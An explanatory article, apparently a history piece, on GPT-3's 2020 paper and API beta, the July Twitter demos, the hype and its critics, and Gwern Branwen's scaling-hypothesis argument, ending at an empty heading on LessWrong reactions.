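# The GPT-3 demos on Twitter in July 2020 and the argument over scaling

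## GPT-3 and its private release, May to early July 2020

The American AI laboratory OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper on 28 May 2020. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, and it was then the largest of its kind. OpenAI did not publish the model itself, but from June it let selected people use GPT-3 over the internet. In July some of them posted demonstrations on Twitter in which GPT-3 wrote computer code, page layouts and essays from a few lines of instruction. The posts drew excitement and warnings against hype, and added to a dispute over whether larger models of the same kind would become generally intelligent.

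### Predicting the next piece of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 words each. Given some text, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The cat sat on the", the words "mat" and "floor" would get high probabilities and "parliament" a tiny one. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model to get the next one. GPT-3 produced all the essays and code in the 2020 demos this way.

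The model computes these probabilities through a very long calculation, and the adjustable numbers in that calculation are its parameters. To set their values, a training program has the model assign probabilities to the next token at each position in human-written text, then checks how much probability the true next token received. The loss measures how badly the model did. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of that probability, so certainty about the right token would give a loss of zero. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to more text. The model learns things like the rules of grammar and the capital of France because they help it predict text, without anyone entering them by hand.

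*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which used the same basic approach as GPT-2 but enlarged almost every part of it. GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 117 times as many and ten times as many as any earlier model of comparable design. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of these came from a filtered crawl of the web and 22% from a more selective collection of web pages, while books and English Wikipedia supplied the rest. The team also trained seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens to isolate the effect of size.

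### Prompts and worked examples

A user steers GPT-3 with a prompt, the text that the model then continues. Suppose the prompt is this:

```
France: Paris
Japan: Tokyo
Kenya: Nairobi
Peru:
```

The most likely continuation of a document that begins like this is "Lima". The three finished lines make the pattern plain without mentioning capitals, and the colon after "Peru" marks where the answer belongs. The model would probably then start a new line with another country, since such lists seldom end at four, so the user also sets a maximum length or a stopping mark. If the right-hand column read "euro", "yen" and "shilling" instead, the same last line should produce "sol". The answer changes only because the text does, since running a prompt leaves the model's 175 billion parameters unchanged.

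Brown and colleagues use "few-shot learning" to mean giving the model a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, without changing its parameters. They call it one-shot learning when the prompt contains one example, and zero-shot when it contains only an instruction.

Fine-tuning, the usual method until then, changes the model's parameters. A developer gathers examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and trains the model further on them, which produces a separate version for that task. The newsletter Dynamically Typed describes trying both methods on a project that invents podcast episodes. Fine-tuning GPT-2 meant running through a show's past episodes 600 to 1,000 times, which took about half an hour on a graphics processor. With GPT-3, according to the newsletter's *GPT-3 demos*, pasting in about 30 past episodes and typing "Title:" was enough.

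Convenience had a price in accuracy, though a smaller one than before. In the paper's tests GPT-3 usually did better with more examples:

| Test | No example | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Word analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
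| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |

GPT-3's trivia score beat those of the best fine-tuned systems that also had no documents to consult, while its WebQuestions score fell a little short of theirs. On the analogies, the average college applicant had scored 57%. Size mattered a good deal. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones, whereas the 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right only about half the time. GPT-3 solved only a quarter of four-digit sums, and none of the models could spell a word backwards. GPT-3 also did poorly on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. A bug had let some test questions into the training text. Brown and colleagues found that this had little effect on most tests, but they marked or withheld the scores they thought it had inflated.

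Brown and colleagues did not settle whether the examples in a prompt teach the model a new task or only indicate which of the many tasks familiar from training the text calls for. The second explanation seems sufficient for capitals, because the parameters already link Peru to Lima and the examples pick out that link from all the others. The stray-symbol task is harder to explain this way. GPT-3 almost never managed it without examples, and strings of that kind are unlikely to be common on the web. Brown and colleagues took both facts as a sign of real learning from the prompt, but conceded that they could not be certain. In another trial they gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented verb, "to farduddle", meaning to jump up and down very fast. It produced a sensible sentence about a little sister who started "doing these crazy farduddles" during a game of tag.

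Later work has made the mechanism less mysterious, at least for simple tasks. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) tested more than 40 such tasks, including matching countries to capitals, on openly available models smaller than GPT-3. The experiments examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. In GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, the combined output of just ten heads was enough to represent a task. Adding that output to the model's internal state improved its answers even when the prompt held no examples. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), inserting a signal extracted from prompts like "hot: cold" while the model processes the prompt "good:" makes it answer "bad". So a handful of examples can set up a compact internal marker for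 "give the opposite". That fits selecting a known task better than learning one from nothing, although it does not settle what happens with invented words.

GPT-3 continued documents. Unlike later chatbots, it had not been trained to follow instructions, so a good prompt had to look like the start of a document in which the desired text would come next. When Brown and colleagues supplied the opening sentence of a news story, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies. Placing three complete news articles before the headline fixed this. Readers who then had to tell GPT-3's short articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

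### Temperature and the length limit

The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At temperature 1 these stay the same. At 0.5 they become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. Marcus and Davis, two critics of GPT-3 who had tests run on it in August 2020, used 0 for one series and 0.7 for another. Low temperatures suit code and factual questions, while higher ones suit fiction but produce more nonsense. Higher temperatures also let a user run the same prompt repeatedly and keep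 the best result.

The second constraint is length. GPT-3 can process at most 2,048 tokens at once, around 1,400 English words, including both the prompt and its continuation. Typically 10 to 100 worked examples fit, and the podcast project reached the limit at about 30. Text beyond the limit doesn't affect the output, so GPT-3 continues a long story without access to its beginning.

### The API

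Two weeks after the paper, on 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced its first commercial product, which it called the API. An API lets one program use another; here, a developer's program sent text to a model on OpenAI's servers and received the continuation. OpenAI described it as "text in, text out" and suggested that users could "program" it by showing it a few examples of what they wanted. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that this took "no machine learning expertise" (Vanian, 2020, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*). Users could also type prompts into a web page and watch the text appear, which made demos easy to film.

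OpenAI gave several reasons for keeping the model on its own servers. It wanted the income, and few organisations outside large companies could have run such a big model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* estimated that it needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI also wanted control over how the model was used. It had held back the full version of GPT-2 for months because it worried about disinformation. It could cut off an API customer who used the model for spam or harassment, but it could not recall a model once published. Keeping the model private also meant that outsiders could not inspect it, and those without an invitation could not check the demos others posted. The original was later withdrawn, and OpenAI's *davinci-002* is a replacement for the largest of the original models, so rerunning a 2020 prompt on it does not test the model used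 in the demos.

In the announcement, OpenAI also mentioned training the model further on a customer's own data, but ordinary users did not have that option in July. On 18 July, Shreya Shankar posted a summary of the API's documentation, which the website AIhub preserved in a collection of tweets about GPT-3. According to her summary, users could choose among four models of different sizes but could not fine-tune them, and had "basically only one function", which was to enter text and get the next tokens back. The July demos therefore relied on prompts and ordinary software around the model.

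### The first users and the waitlist

OpenAI opened the API as a private beta, a trial by invitation. It was free for the first two months, and anyone could ask for access through a waitlist. Several companies had tried the service before the launch. According to a Bloomberg report cited in Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI's GPT-3*, Casetext used it to improve its search tool for lawyers, MessageBird used it for customer service, and Quizlet used it to make study materials. Other early testers included Reddit and Latitude, the maker of the text-adventure game AI Dungeon. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also had access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would not say when the API would open to everyone: "We would rather be on the too-slow than the too-fast side."

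A few individuals also had early access. Janelle Shane, who writes a humorous blog about AI, published *This is the OpenAI API* on launch day. Shane had prompted GPT-3 with 15 tweets from an account that rates people's dogs, each preceded by the dog's name and a topic, and it wrote new ones on request, including a rating for a tentacled Cthulhu. About 19 in 20 were reasonable. When Shane tried the same with tweets from a less formulaic account, only about a third were entertaining and one in 20 sounded like something Shane might write. Few users published such counts, and Shane's show how much the success rate depended on how regular the pattern was.

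Accounts differ on when the wider invitations began. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, from 20 July, places the start of the "drip-feeding" in the previous week. That is probably too late, since Dynamically Typed's July issue has invitations going out over "the past few weeks", and the programmer Kevin Lacker had already posted the results of a conversational test of GPT-3 on 6 July. More likely, a few invitations went out in June and the number grew during July. Many people waited much longer. OpenAI refused access to Marcus and Davis, and by September its separate programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants. OpenAI dropped the waitlist on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021).

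### A quiet reception

The paper had drawn little attention. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had experimented at length with GPT-2, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay begun in May 2020 and revised since, that it met with "remarkably little interest from researchers" and that OpenAI had not even written a blog post about it. Branwen was not a neutral observer, since the essay argues that the field had missed the result's importance. There was some discussion, including a critical review by the blogger nostalgebraist, and the press covered the API in June. The Star's *Trillions of words analysed, OpenAI sets loose AI language colossus* (2020) said the system's abilities seemed "to border on wizardry at times". But much of that coverage treated the launch as business news about a research laboratory that had begun selling products, and Vanian's article mentions GPT-3 as one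 of the technologies behind the API.

According to Branwen, the public noticed GPT-3 once people could try it live. The dates in later histories support this. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of the field from Stanford University, dates the unveiling of GPT-3 to July 2020, the month when a generator of web-page layouts spread across Twitter, although the paper had been public since May.

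## The July demos, the excitement and the warnings

### Parodies, poems and a user manual

The first experiments to draw notice were literary. Gwern Branwen spent a week with the API in June and published a long web page of GPT-3's poems, puns, dialogues and parodies, including an attempt at the poetry machine's verses from Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*. Branwen, who had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry, judged that GPT-3 wrote better poems without fine-tuning and could parody a style, which Branwen had not seen GPT-2 do.

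Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, followed on 9 July with *GPT-3: An AI that's eerily good at writing almost anything*. Sabeti used short prompts, one of which described a detective screenplay by Raymond Chandler about Harry Potter and gave a title and byline. GPT-3 continued with a dingy office and a haggard Potter in a ratty tweed suit, brooding over a photograph of a blonde. Another prompt led to a user manual for the flux capacitor, the time-travel device from *Back to the Future*, with six bobby pins and one chicken on the packing list. Towards the end, the manual repeats whole sentences about a flashing display, and three warnings refer to a "step 10 below". Sabeti disclosed that about two thirds of the samples were the best of a few tries, but still thought that general AI "might not be too far away".

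### Sharif Shameem's layout generator

Demos of GPT-3 writing code caused more excitement than its parodies. On 13 July the web developer Sharif Shameem posted a video of a program that generated a web page from a plain description.

Shameem began by writing two samples, each pairing a description with the code for it. The code was JSX, a notation that mixes the tags of ordinary web pages with the programming language JavaScript. With invented samples, such a prompt might look like this:

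```
description: a red button that says Stop
code: <button style={{backgroundColor: 'red'}}>Stop</button>

description: large blue text that says Hello
code: <h1 style={{color: 'blue'}}>Hello</h1>

description: a button that looks like a watermelon
code:
```

Shameem actually used the last description, according to MIT Technology Review. When a user typed it into the box, the program placed it below the samples and sent the whole text to GPT-3. The most likely continuation was more JSX, so GPT-3 produced JSX, one token at a time. Shameem's program then displayed the result as a page, as it would code from a human programmer. GPT-3 only wrote text and had no access to the picture. The description mentions neither colours nor code, so GPT-3 had to connect the fruit with its colours and the colours with the right code.

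Business Insider reported that another description asked for the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons, and the program produced a copy of Google's home page. Shameem said in a tweet that AIhub collected that the program failed on a few things, such as tables, whose code exceeded a limit of 512 tokens.

Business Insider also wrote that Shameem had trained the tool on code from GitHub and Stack Overflow, where programmers share their work. This is probably a misunderstanding, because users of the API could not train GPT-3 at the time. Max Woolf, who had built popular tools for GPT-2 and had access to the beta, wrote on the blog minimaxir that people commonly misunderstood the demos as involving new training data. GPT-3's training text from the web already included a good deal of code. The demo makers added to the confusion by saying they had "trained" GPT-3 when they had put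 examples in a prompt.

The games programmer John Carmack called the discovery that GPT-3 could "sort of write code" almost accidental, and admitted to "a slight shiver".

### From a working app to a code explainer

On 17 July Shameem went beyond layouts and had GPT-3 write small working apps in React, a JavaScript library for building interactive pages. Besides looking right, an app has to keep track of something, such as a bank balance that changes when the user presses a button. Branwen, who lists this demo and a very simple to-do list, reports that the code often worked or needed fairly minor fixes. One web developer shared the tweet in *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends* and wrote that it was "both amazing and freaking me out". A fellow developer with eight years' experience replied that many earlier tools had also been expected to make them obsolete. Shameem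 expected the number of programmers to grow.

The same day, the investor Delian Asparouhov gave GPT-3 the first half of a memo about the company Sword Health. GPT-3 continued it for a few paragraphs, including a section on risk and long-term strategy. Asparouhov's tweet, which Business of Business reproduced, opens and closes with expletives and calls the text "relatively cohesive". Investment memos usually go on to discuss risk and strategy, so a good predictor of text should produce such a section. A reader would have to know the company to tell whether the section named its real risks.

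On 18 July, Manuel Araoz, a co-founder of the software company OpenZeppelin, published an essay on the personal website maraoz whose title called GPT-3 possibly the biggest thing since bitcoin. The narrator describes posting GPT-3's sentences on a bitcoin forum, where people took them for the work of an intelligent system. Araoz then discloses that GPT-3 wrote all of the preceding text and that the experiments never took place. The prompt was a copy of Araoz's home page, with a short biography followed by a date, title, tags, summary and the words "Full text:". Araoz ran it fewer than ten times, chose the version closest to Araoz's own style, and changed only spacing and formatting. An attentive reader could have noticed that the narrator promises a table of results that never appears and claims to have used GPT-3 throughout May, before the API existed.

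Jordan Singer's demo appeared on Twitter on the same day with the words "This changes everything". It was a plugin for Figma, a program for designing the screens of apps and websites. A user described an app, and a design appeared. Singer explained the method in the Twitter thread, posted as jsngr (2020), and in a newsletter issue the next day, *I build my ideas #8* (2020). The prompt held two examples, each matching a description of an app with a structured list of its parts in a format called JSON. For a photo-sharing app, part of the list reads:

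```
"photos": [
  {"icon": "user"},
  {"frame": "photo"},
  ...
]
```

Given a new description, GPT-3 wrote a list in the same form. Ordinary code then drew the outline of a phone screen and placed the listed parts on it in order. For a photo, it fetched a sample picture from the image library Unsplash, and for each named icon, it fetched a ready-made drawing from an icon collection. Singer had adapted this code from an earlier plugin that could handle only one instruction at a time, like "draw a red circle". GPT-3's translation of loose English into an orderly list was new and useful, but the visible polish came from the code and the ready-made images. The plugin also made assumptions suited to the photo app in the video, and Singer conceded that more was going on in the plugin's own logic "than I'd like to admit".

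On 22 July Amjad Masad of Replit, a service for writing and running code online, showed a tool that worked in the opposite direction, explaining existing code in English. Masad had only just received access to GPT-3. Errors are harder to notice in this kind of demo than in one that produces a button meant to look like a watermelon, because people who need code explained will struggle to check the explanation. Robert Dale (2020) raised the same worry in *GPT-3: What's it good for?* about an app that turned legal language into plain English. Dale thought writing aids were safer because their users can reject a bad draft.

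By then there were dozens of demos. Francis Jervis had GPT-3 translate text into legal language. In an example from Dynamically Typed, it turned a mouldy apartment into a dwelling "infested with toxic and allergenic mold spores". In three hours, Mckay Wrigley built a site that simulates lessons from historical figures, according to Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell proposed horoscopes as the ideal use for GPT-3.

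### How far the excitement spread

Just after the weekend of 18 and 19 July, Business of Business reported that OpenAI's Twitter account had gained 16,000 followers since the paper in May, 5,000 of them in the previous five days. The rise was sharp but small enough to suggest that the excitement was still mostly confined to people who follow technology. The general press soon covered GPT-3 too. Axios' *Meet the AI that can write* (2020), from 22 July, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought GPT-3 was a contender for the "most spectacularly newsworthy happening of 2020". The technology writer Azeem Azhar answered complaints about GPT-3's flaws by pointing out that Gutenberg's first press was presumably worse than a modern one. Dale found the mainstream headlines more alarmist than the articles beneath them.

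OpenAI did little of the publicity itself. In *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype*, Delip Rao (2020) suspected that OpenAI was deliberately giving access to enthusiastic builders so that their videos would serve as advertising. Most of the early videos seemed to Rao to come from alumni of Y Combinator, the start-up programme that Altman used to run, although Rao had no figures for this. Investors, who often knew little about the technology, then shared the videos. Rao also thought that people with new access had a motive to post almost anything, since a screenshot showed that they had been given access.

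### What one good result reveals

Woolf's blog post, *Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API*, was out by 18 July, when Simon Willison (2020) linked to it. Woolf considered GPT-3 far better on average than other text generators. But the demos did not show how slow it was, and a user watching an unchanging screen could not tell whether it was working or broken. Many demo makers kept their prompts secret, which gave the results some mystique but gave a business little protection, because every competitor had the same model and could work out a similar prompt. Woolf also expected the price to make many start-ups unworkable, which looks too pessimistic for small jobs. Dale reports that prices leaked later in the year included $100 a month for 2 million generated tokens. At that rate, three attempts at a 512-token layout would have cost about 8 cents.

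Selection was the more serious problem. Woolf had GPT-3 write joke tweets modelled on Woolf's own and found 30 to 40% of them usable. That was a large improvement on GPT-2's 5 to 10%, but most of the jokes still failed.

People post their successes. If each try independently has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 35%, the chance that five tries all fail is 0.65⁵, or about 12%, which leaves an 88% chance of having something to post. The table shows the same calculation for GPT-2's jokes, using the middle of Woolf's range, and for a hypothetical tool that nearly always works.

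| Success rate per try | Chance of a success in 5 tries | In 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (GPT-2's jokes) | 32% | 79% |
| 35% (GPT-3's jokes) | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 95% (imaginary tool) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A viewer who sees one good joke therefore learns very little about which tool made it. In five tries, a tool that succeeds 35% of the time would produce a joke to post almost as surely as one that succeeds 95% of the time. Even GPT-2 would usually produce one in 20 tries. Viewers need to know the number of tries, but apart from Sabeti, Araoz and a few others, people rarely gave it. Real tries are also not fully independent, since a bad prompt can spoil all of them. At temperature 0, which Woolf recommended for code, repeating a prompt gains nothing, so the user has to reword it.

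Branwen and Woolf, working separately, each found that roughly one in three to five of GPT-3's attempts was good, Branwen with poems and Woolf with jokes. With GPT-2, Branwen had read 50 to 100 poems to find one worth showing. With GPT-3 it took about five, and perhaps only three. Branwen and Woolf both judged by personal taste, and Branwen's figure leaves out the failed attempts made before the prompt was right.

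How much this matters depends on the use. A poet can throw away four poems and keep the fifth. Woolf thought a failure rate of 60 to 70% was plainly unsuitable for a product that has to answer a customer correctly the first time. A programmer who needs three slow attempts to get a usable component might be better off writing it by hand. Rao advised treating the videos as an upper bound on what the technology could do at the time. That is fair for typical results, though a better prompt could sometimes beat the one in the video.

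### Offensive output

Woolf had also tried imitating an edgy Twitter account and spent a great deal of time removing racist and sexist text, which was more common at higher temperatures. OpenAI's web page for testing prompts warned users that they were using the "raw model", without a filter for biased output. The page had a detector for toxic text, but the API that apps used did not have one yet.

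On 18 July Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, posted results from an app that wrote a tweet about any word a user entered. He had entered "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust", and several of the tweets were offensive. He called GPT-3 creative but "unsafe due to harmful biases", and wanted more progress before anyone put such models into products. According to Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World*, he also suggested that OpenAI might have released the API too early.

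Altman replied that OpenAI shared the concern, and that this was a large part of why it was starting with a beta and reviewing the safety of apps before they could go live. He wrote that OpenAI did "not (yet) have a service in production for billions of users", a pointed remark to make to Facebook, and that it wanted to learn before it did. His reply explained why the wider plan was cautious, but Pesenti had got the tweets from an app that an outsider could already use.

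Pesenti's examples were also selected, so they don't show how often the app wrote such things. The rate matters less for this complaint than for a claim that GPT-3 can reliably write jokes, because an app that insults even one user in a thousand is already a problem for whoever runs it. Later tests also suggested that offensive output was not rare. In August the researcher Abubakar Abid reported that it was hard to get GPT-3 to write text about Muslims that did not involve violence.

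### Altman's tweet

Altman's best-known comment came on 19 July, when he tweeted, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." He called the model impressive but said it had "serious weaknesses" and sometimes made "very silly mistakes". He also wrote that "AI is going to change the world" and that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse", with much still to figure out. Altman was lowering expectations of this model while raising them for its successors, so people who took GPT-3 as a sign of much stronger systems to come could have agreed with the whole tweet.

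Much of the press kept only the first part of Altman's tweet. Tech Brew quoted just the opening sentence. *Generation Text*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, used only the part about weaknesses and mistakes, under the label "Hype alert". Synced used "way too much" in its headline and did not mention the early glimpse until its last paragraph. In December Dale quoted the hype and the silly mistakes, joined by an ellipsis, and left out the prediction. In these shorter versions Altman sounds like one more sceptic. MIT Technology Review printed the full tweet on 20 July, and The Independent quoted both halves the same day, in a passage reproduced by Mind Matters' *GPT-3 Is "Mindblowing" If You Don't Question It Too Closely*. Altman posted a similar warning in January 2025, after rumours fed partly by Branwen. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, reported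 that he wrote that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and that OpenAI had not built general AI.

### What became of the code demos

OpenAI soon measured how well GPT-3 could "sort of write code". In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested models on 164 short programming problems. GPT-3 solved none. Codex, a related model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code, solved 28.8% with one try at each problem and about 70% with 100 tries. By February 2026, a co-chief executive of Spotify was saying that the company's best developers had "not written a single line of code since December", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026). Tests have become harder as models have improved. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask whether the maintainers of a real project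 would accept a model's changes, judging the code's quality as well as whether it runs. In a later version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an AI agent works alone on one real open-source issue and is graded using hidden tests and a rubric, written by maintainers, that covers correct behaviour, coding style and the project's conventions.

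## Gwern's case for scaling and its first critics

Before the July demos appeared, Gwern Branwen had concluded from GPT-3 that if a hundredfold increase in size had turned GPT-2 into this, another increase might bring something much closer to general intelligence. A bibliography dates *The Scaling Hypothesis* to 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI's paper came out, and Branwen featured the commentary in a newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020). The essay's opening discussion places a music model from April 2020 "just weeks ago", so that part probably dates from May or June. Judging by internal references, other passages date from about August, October and December 2020, and one short note is from October 2025.

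According to the scaling hypothesis, simple neural networks become generally intelligent if they are large enough and have enough data and computing power. Branwen believed that the prevailing view at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was different. In that view, researchers still had to invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence before scale would help.

### What a better predictor has to learn

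Branwen's argument starts from what a model must learn to predict text better. The essay measures prediction error in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits, because each character is stored as one of 256 values. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare lowers this to about 5. Learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", lowers it to just under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines. Branwen estimates that people are at about 0.7. The figures are rough and come partly from watching small models that predicted single characters, whereas GPT-3 predicts tokens.

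The errors that remain at the end add little to the average but matter a great deal to a reader. One of Branwen's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random adds one bit of error, or 0.014 bits for each of the sentence's 73 characters. If someone in a story speaks ten sentences after dying, the error per character is even smaller. To remove such errors, a model has to keep track of who is alive, what a freezer does to ice cream and what each person in the story knows. Branwen concluded that if a model could predict any text as well as a person can, it could do any writing job, and its understanding would be hard to deny.

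This argument concerns a predictor that nobody had built, as Branwen admitted. In a passage written by 2021, Branwen said the argument "never struck me as convincing" and felt like a magic trick. Training might need more text than exists. The model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or its design might be incapable of abstraction. GPT-3's results persuaded Branwen. They are much weaker evidence than a proof, but they help show whether the approach works in practice.

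### The loss curve

Brown and colleagues plotted loss against computing power for their eight models and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The loss fell along a smooth curve of a kind called a power law. GPT-3 lay close to it, although OpenAI's earlier measurements had stopped at about a hundredth of the computing power. Branwen had expected the improvement to slow by 100 billion parameters. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses this formula for the curve:

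```
loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)
```

*C* is the computing power spent on training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of 1.73. Because the exponent is small, ten times more computing power lowers the loss by only about 10%.

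| Computing power | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 10 times GPT-3 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 100 times | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 times | 1.24 | 3.5 |
| 2.2 million times | 0.86 | 2.4 |

Perplexity expresses the same quantity more intuitively. A perplexity of 5.7 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 5.7 equally likely tokens.

Branwen writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the two figures appear to be in different units. Branwen obtained 3.32 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, which gives bits. The formula for GPT-3's loss continues OpenAI's earlier work on scaling laws, which measured loss in nats, using natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, so the loss fell by about a quarter, though this still compares results on two different collections of text.

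The correction slightly helps Branwen's case. Branwen asked what another 30% reduction might bring if a 50% reduction had already brought so much. In consistent units, the loss fell by 25% from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and would fall by another 28% with a thousandfold increase in computing power, so the next step would be at least as large as the last.

The formula sets no lower limit on loss, but the curve cannot continue for ever because every text contains choices that no model could predict. OpenAI's own scaling laws would also conflict much sooner. According to *the scaling inconsistency*, a post about this problem, one law gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power and another the lowest loss for a given amount of data. OpenAI's recipe for larger models increased the data so slowly that the two predictions would become incompatible at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. That is less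 than three times the computing power used to train GPT-3, and Branwen's thousandfold extrapolation went far beyond it.

### Abilities nobody had designed

GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt impressed Branwen more than its loss did. OpenAI had built no special mechanism for it. Branwen's explanation was that neural networks are "lazy" and memorise whatever they can. A small model can do well by storing a few sums, but the web contains too many to store, so with enough data and parameters, learning a general method for addition becomes easier than memorising. Similarly, a model can better predict text that keeps switching between recipes, quizzes and code if it can work out the current pattern from the first few lines. Branwen offered this as a suggestion, and researchers were still debating the reasons. OpenAI was also less surprised than Branwen implies, since Brown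 and colleagues trained GPT-3 partly to test whether the ability would grow with model size.

A forecast of loss does not show which abilities will appear. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with arithmetic or logic, so a large gain in a rare skill barely changes it. A test score can also jump while the loss falls steadily, as happened with GPT-3's two-digit sums. The post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* had to project larger models' results by extending the scores on each test, because the scaling laws did not predict test scores. In the essay, Branwen asked what future models would learn and whether anyone knew, and answered "I don't know" and "Not that I know of". In December 2020 Branwen added that almost no researcher had been willing to say publicly which abilities would appear at which model size.

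### The price of a larger model

Branwen estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost about $5 million, which was a lot for a university but little for a government or a large company. GPT-3 used only about twice the computing power that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. Branwen thought models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. GPT-3 was also crude. Its design dated from 2018, it could take in only a short text at a time, and it had no images or sound to learn from, so there was plenty to improve besides size.

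Branwen argued that much larger models were affordable and might be far more capable, and that it was reckless to assume otherwise. In a footnote, Branwen guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a human's. If so, matching a human would take 2.2 million times more computing power. The largest AI projects would reach that level in 2027 if they kept doubling their computing power every 3.4 months, as they had been. Branwen called this extrapolation irresponsible and noted that most people expected the trend to break. The human figure was also uncertain, because Branwen had found few tests with results for both people and these models.

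### A disappointing paper

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, read the same paper in late May and found it disappointing, calling GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". People had already learned from GPT-2 how much size could do, nostalgebraist argued, and several groups had since built larger models. Branwen thought the lack of new ideas was the remarkable part, because it meant size alone had brought the improvement.

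The more technical objection concerned learning from examples. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, one example helped GPT-3 but further examples added little. For arithmetic, OpenAI had supplied 50 solved sums, and nostalgebraist asked what GPT-3 could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first 49, since a model that can add should not need so many. The test with invented words seemed much more interesting, but OpenAI had tried it only six times, all successfully, and had not measured how the result depended on the model's size.

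In the discussion that followed on LessWrong, a forum whose members often debate the future of AI, nostalgebraist examined how scores changed with model size. On many tests, including most of those for reading comprehension, the curve was nearly flat by 175 billion parameters and still well below the best fine-tuned systems. A commenter called dxu saw sudden improvements at the largest size on several other tests in the same graphs, but nostalgebraist thought these looked like noise. The graphs had only one model of each size and no error bars, so they could not show who was right. Scores on translation and some tests of common sense were still improving, as nostalgebraist acknowledged. On one of the flat tests, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, a user later closed half the gap by rewriting the prompt, so at least part of that plateau came from the wording OpenAI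 had used.

Finally, nostalgebraist expected people to go on preferring fine-tuning, because a few days spent collecting examples of the exact task had always produced better results than anything achieved without them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the paper mattered because it confirmed a prediction OpenAI had made with GPT-2, that larger models of the same design would become more capable and more general. Although this does not answer the complaint about flat scores, it is a good reply to the complaint that GPT-3 was unoriginal, because a successful prediction is evidence even when the idea is old.

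In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticisms but withdrew the remark that this was about the least interesting paper of its kind imaginable, saying that a jump of this size was worth testing whatever the result. nostalgebraist also admitted to mistaking few-shot learning for a way of studying the model, because it had seemed so obviously impractical. The release of the API came as a complete surprise.

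### Alarm on LessWrong

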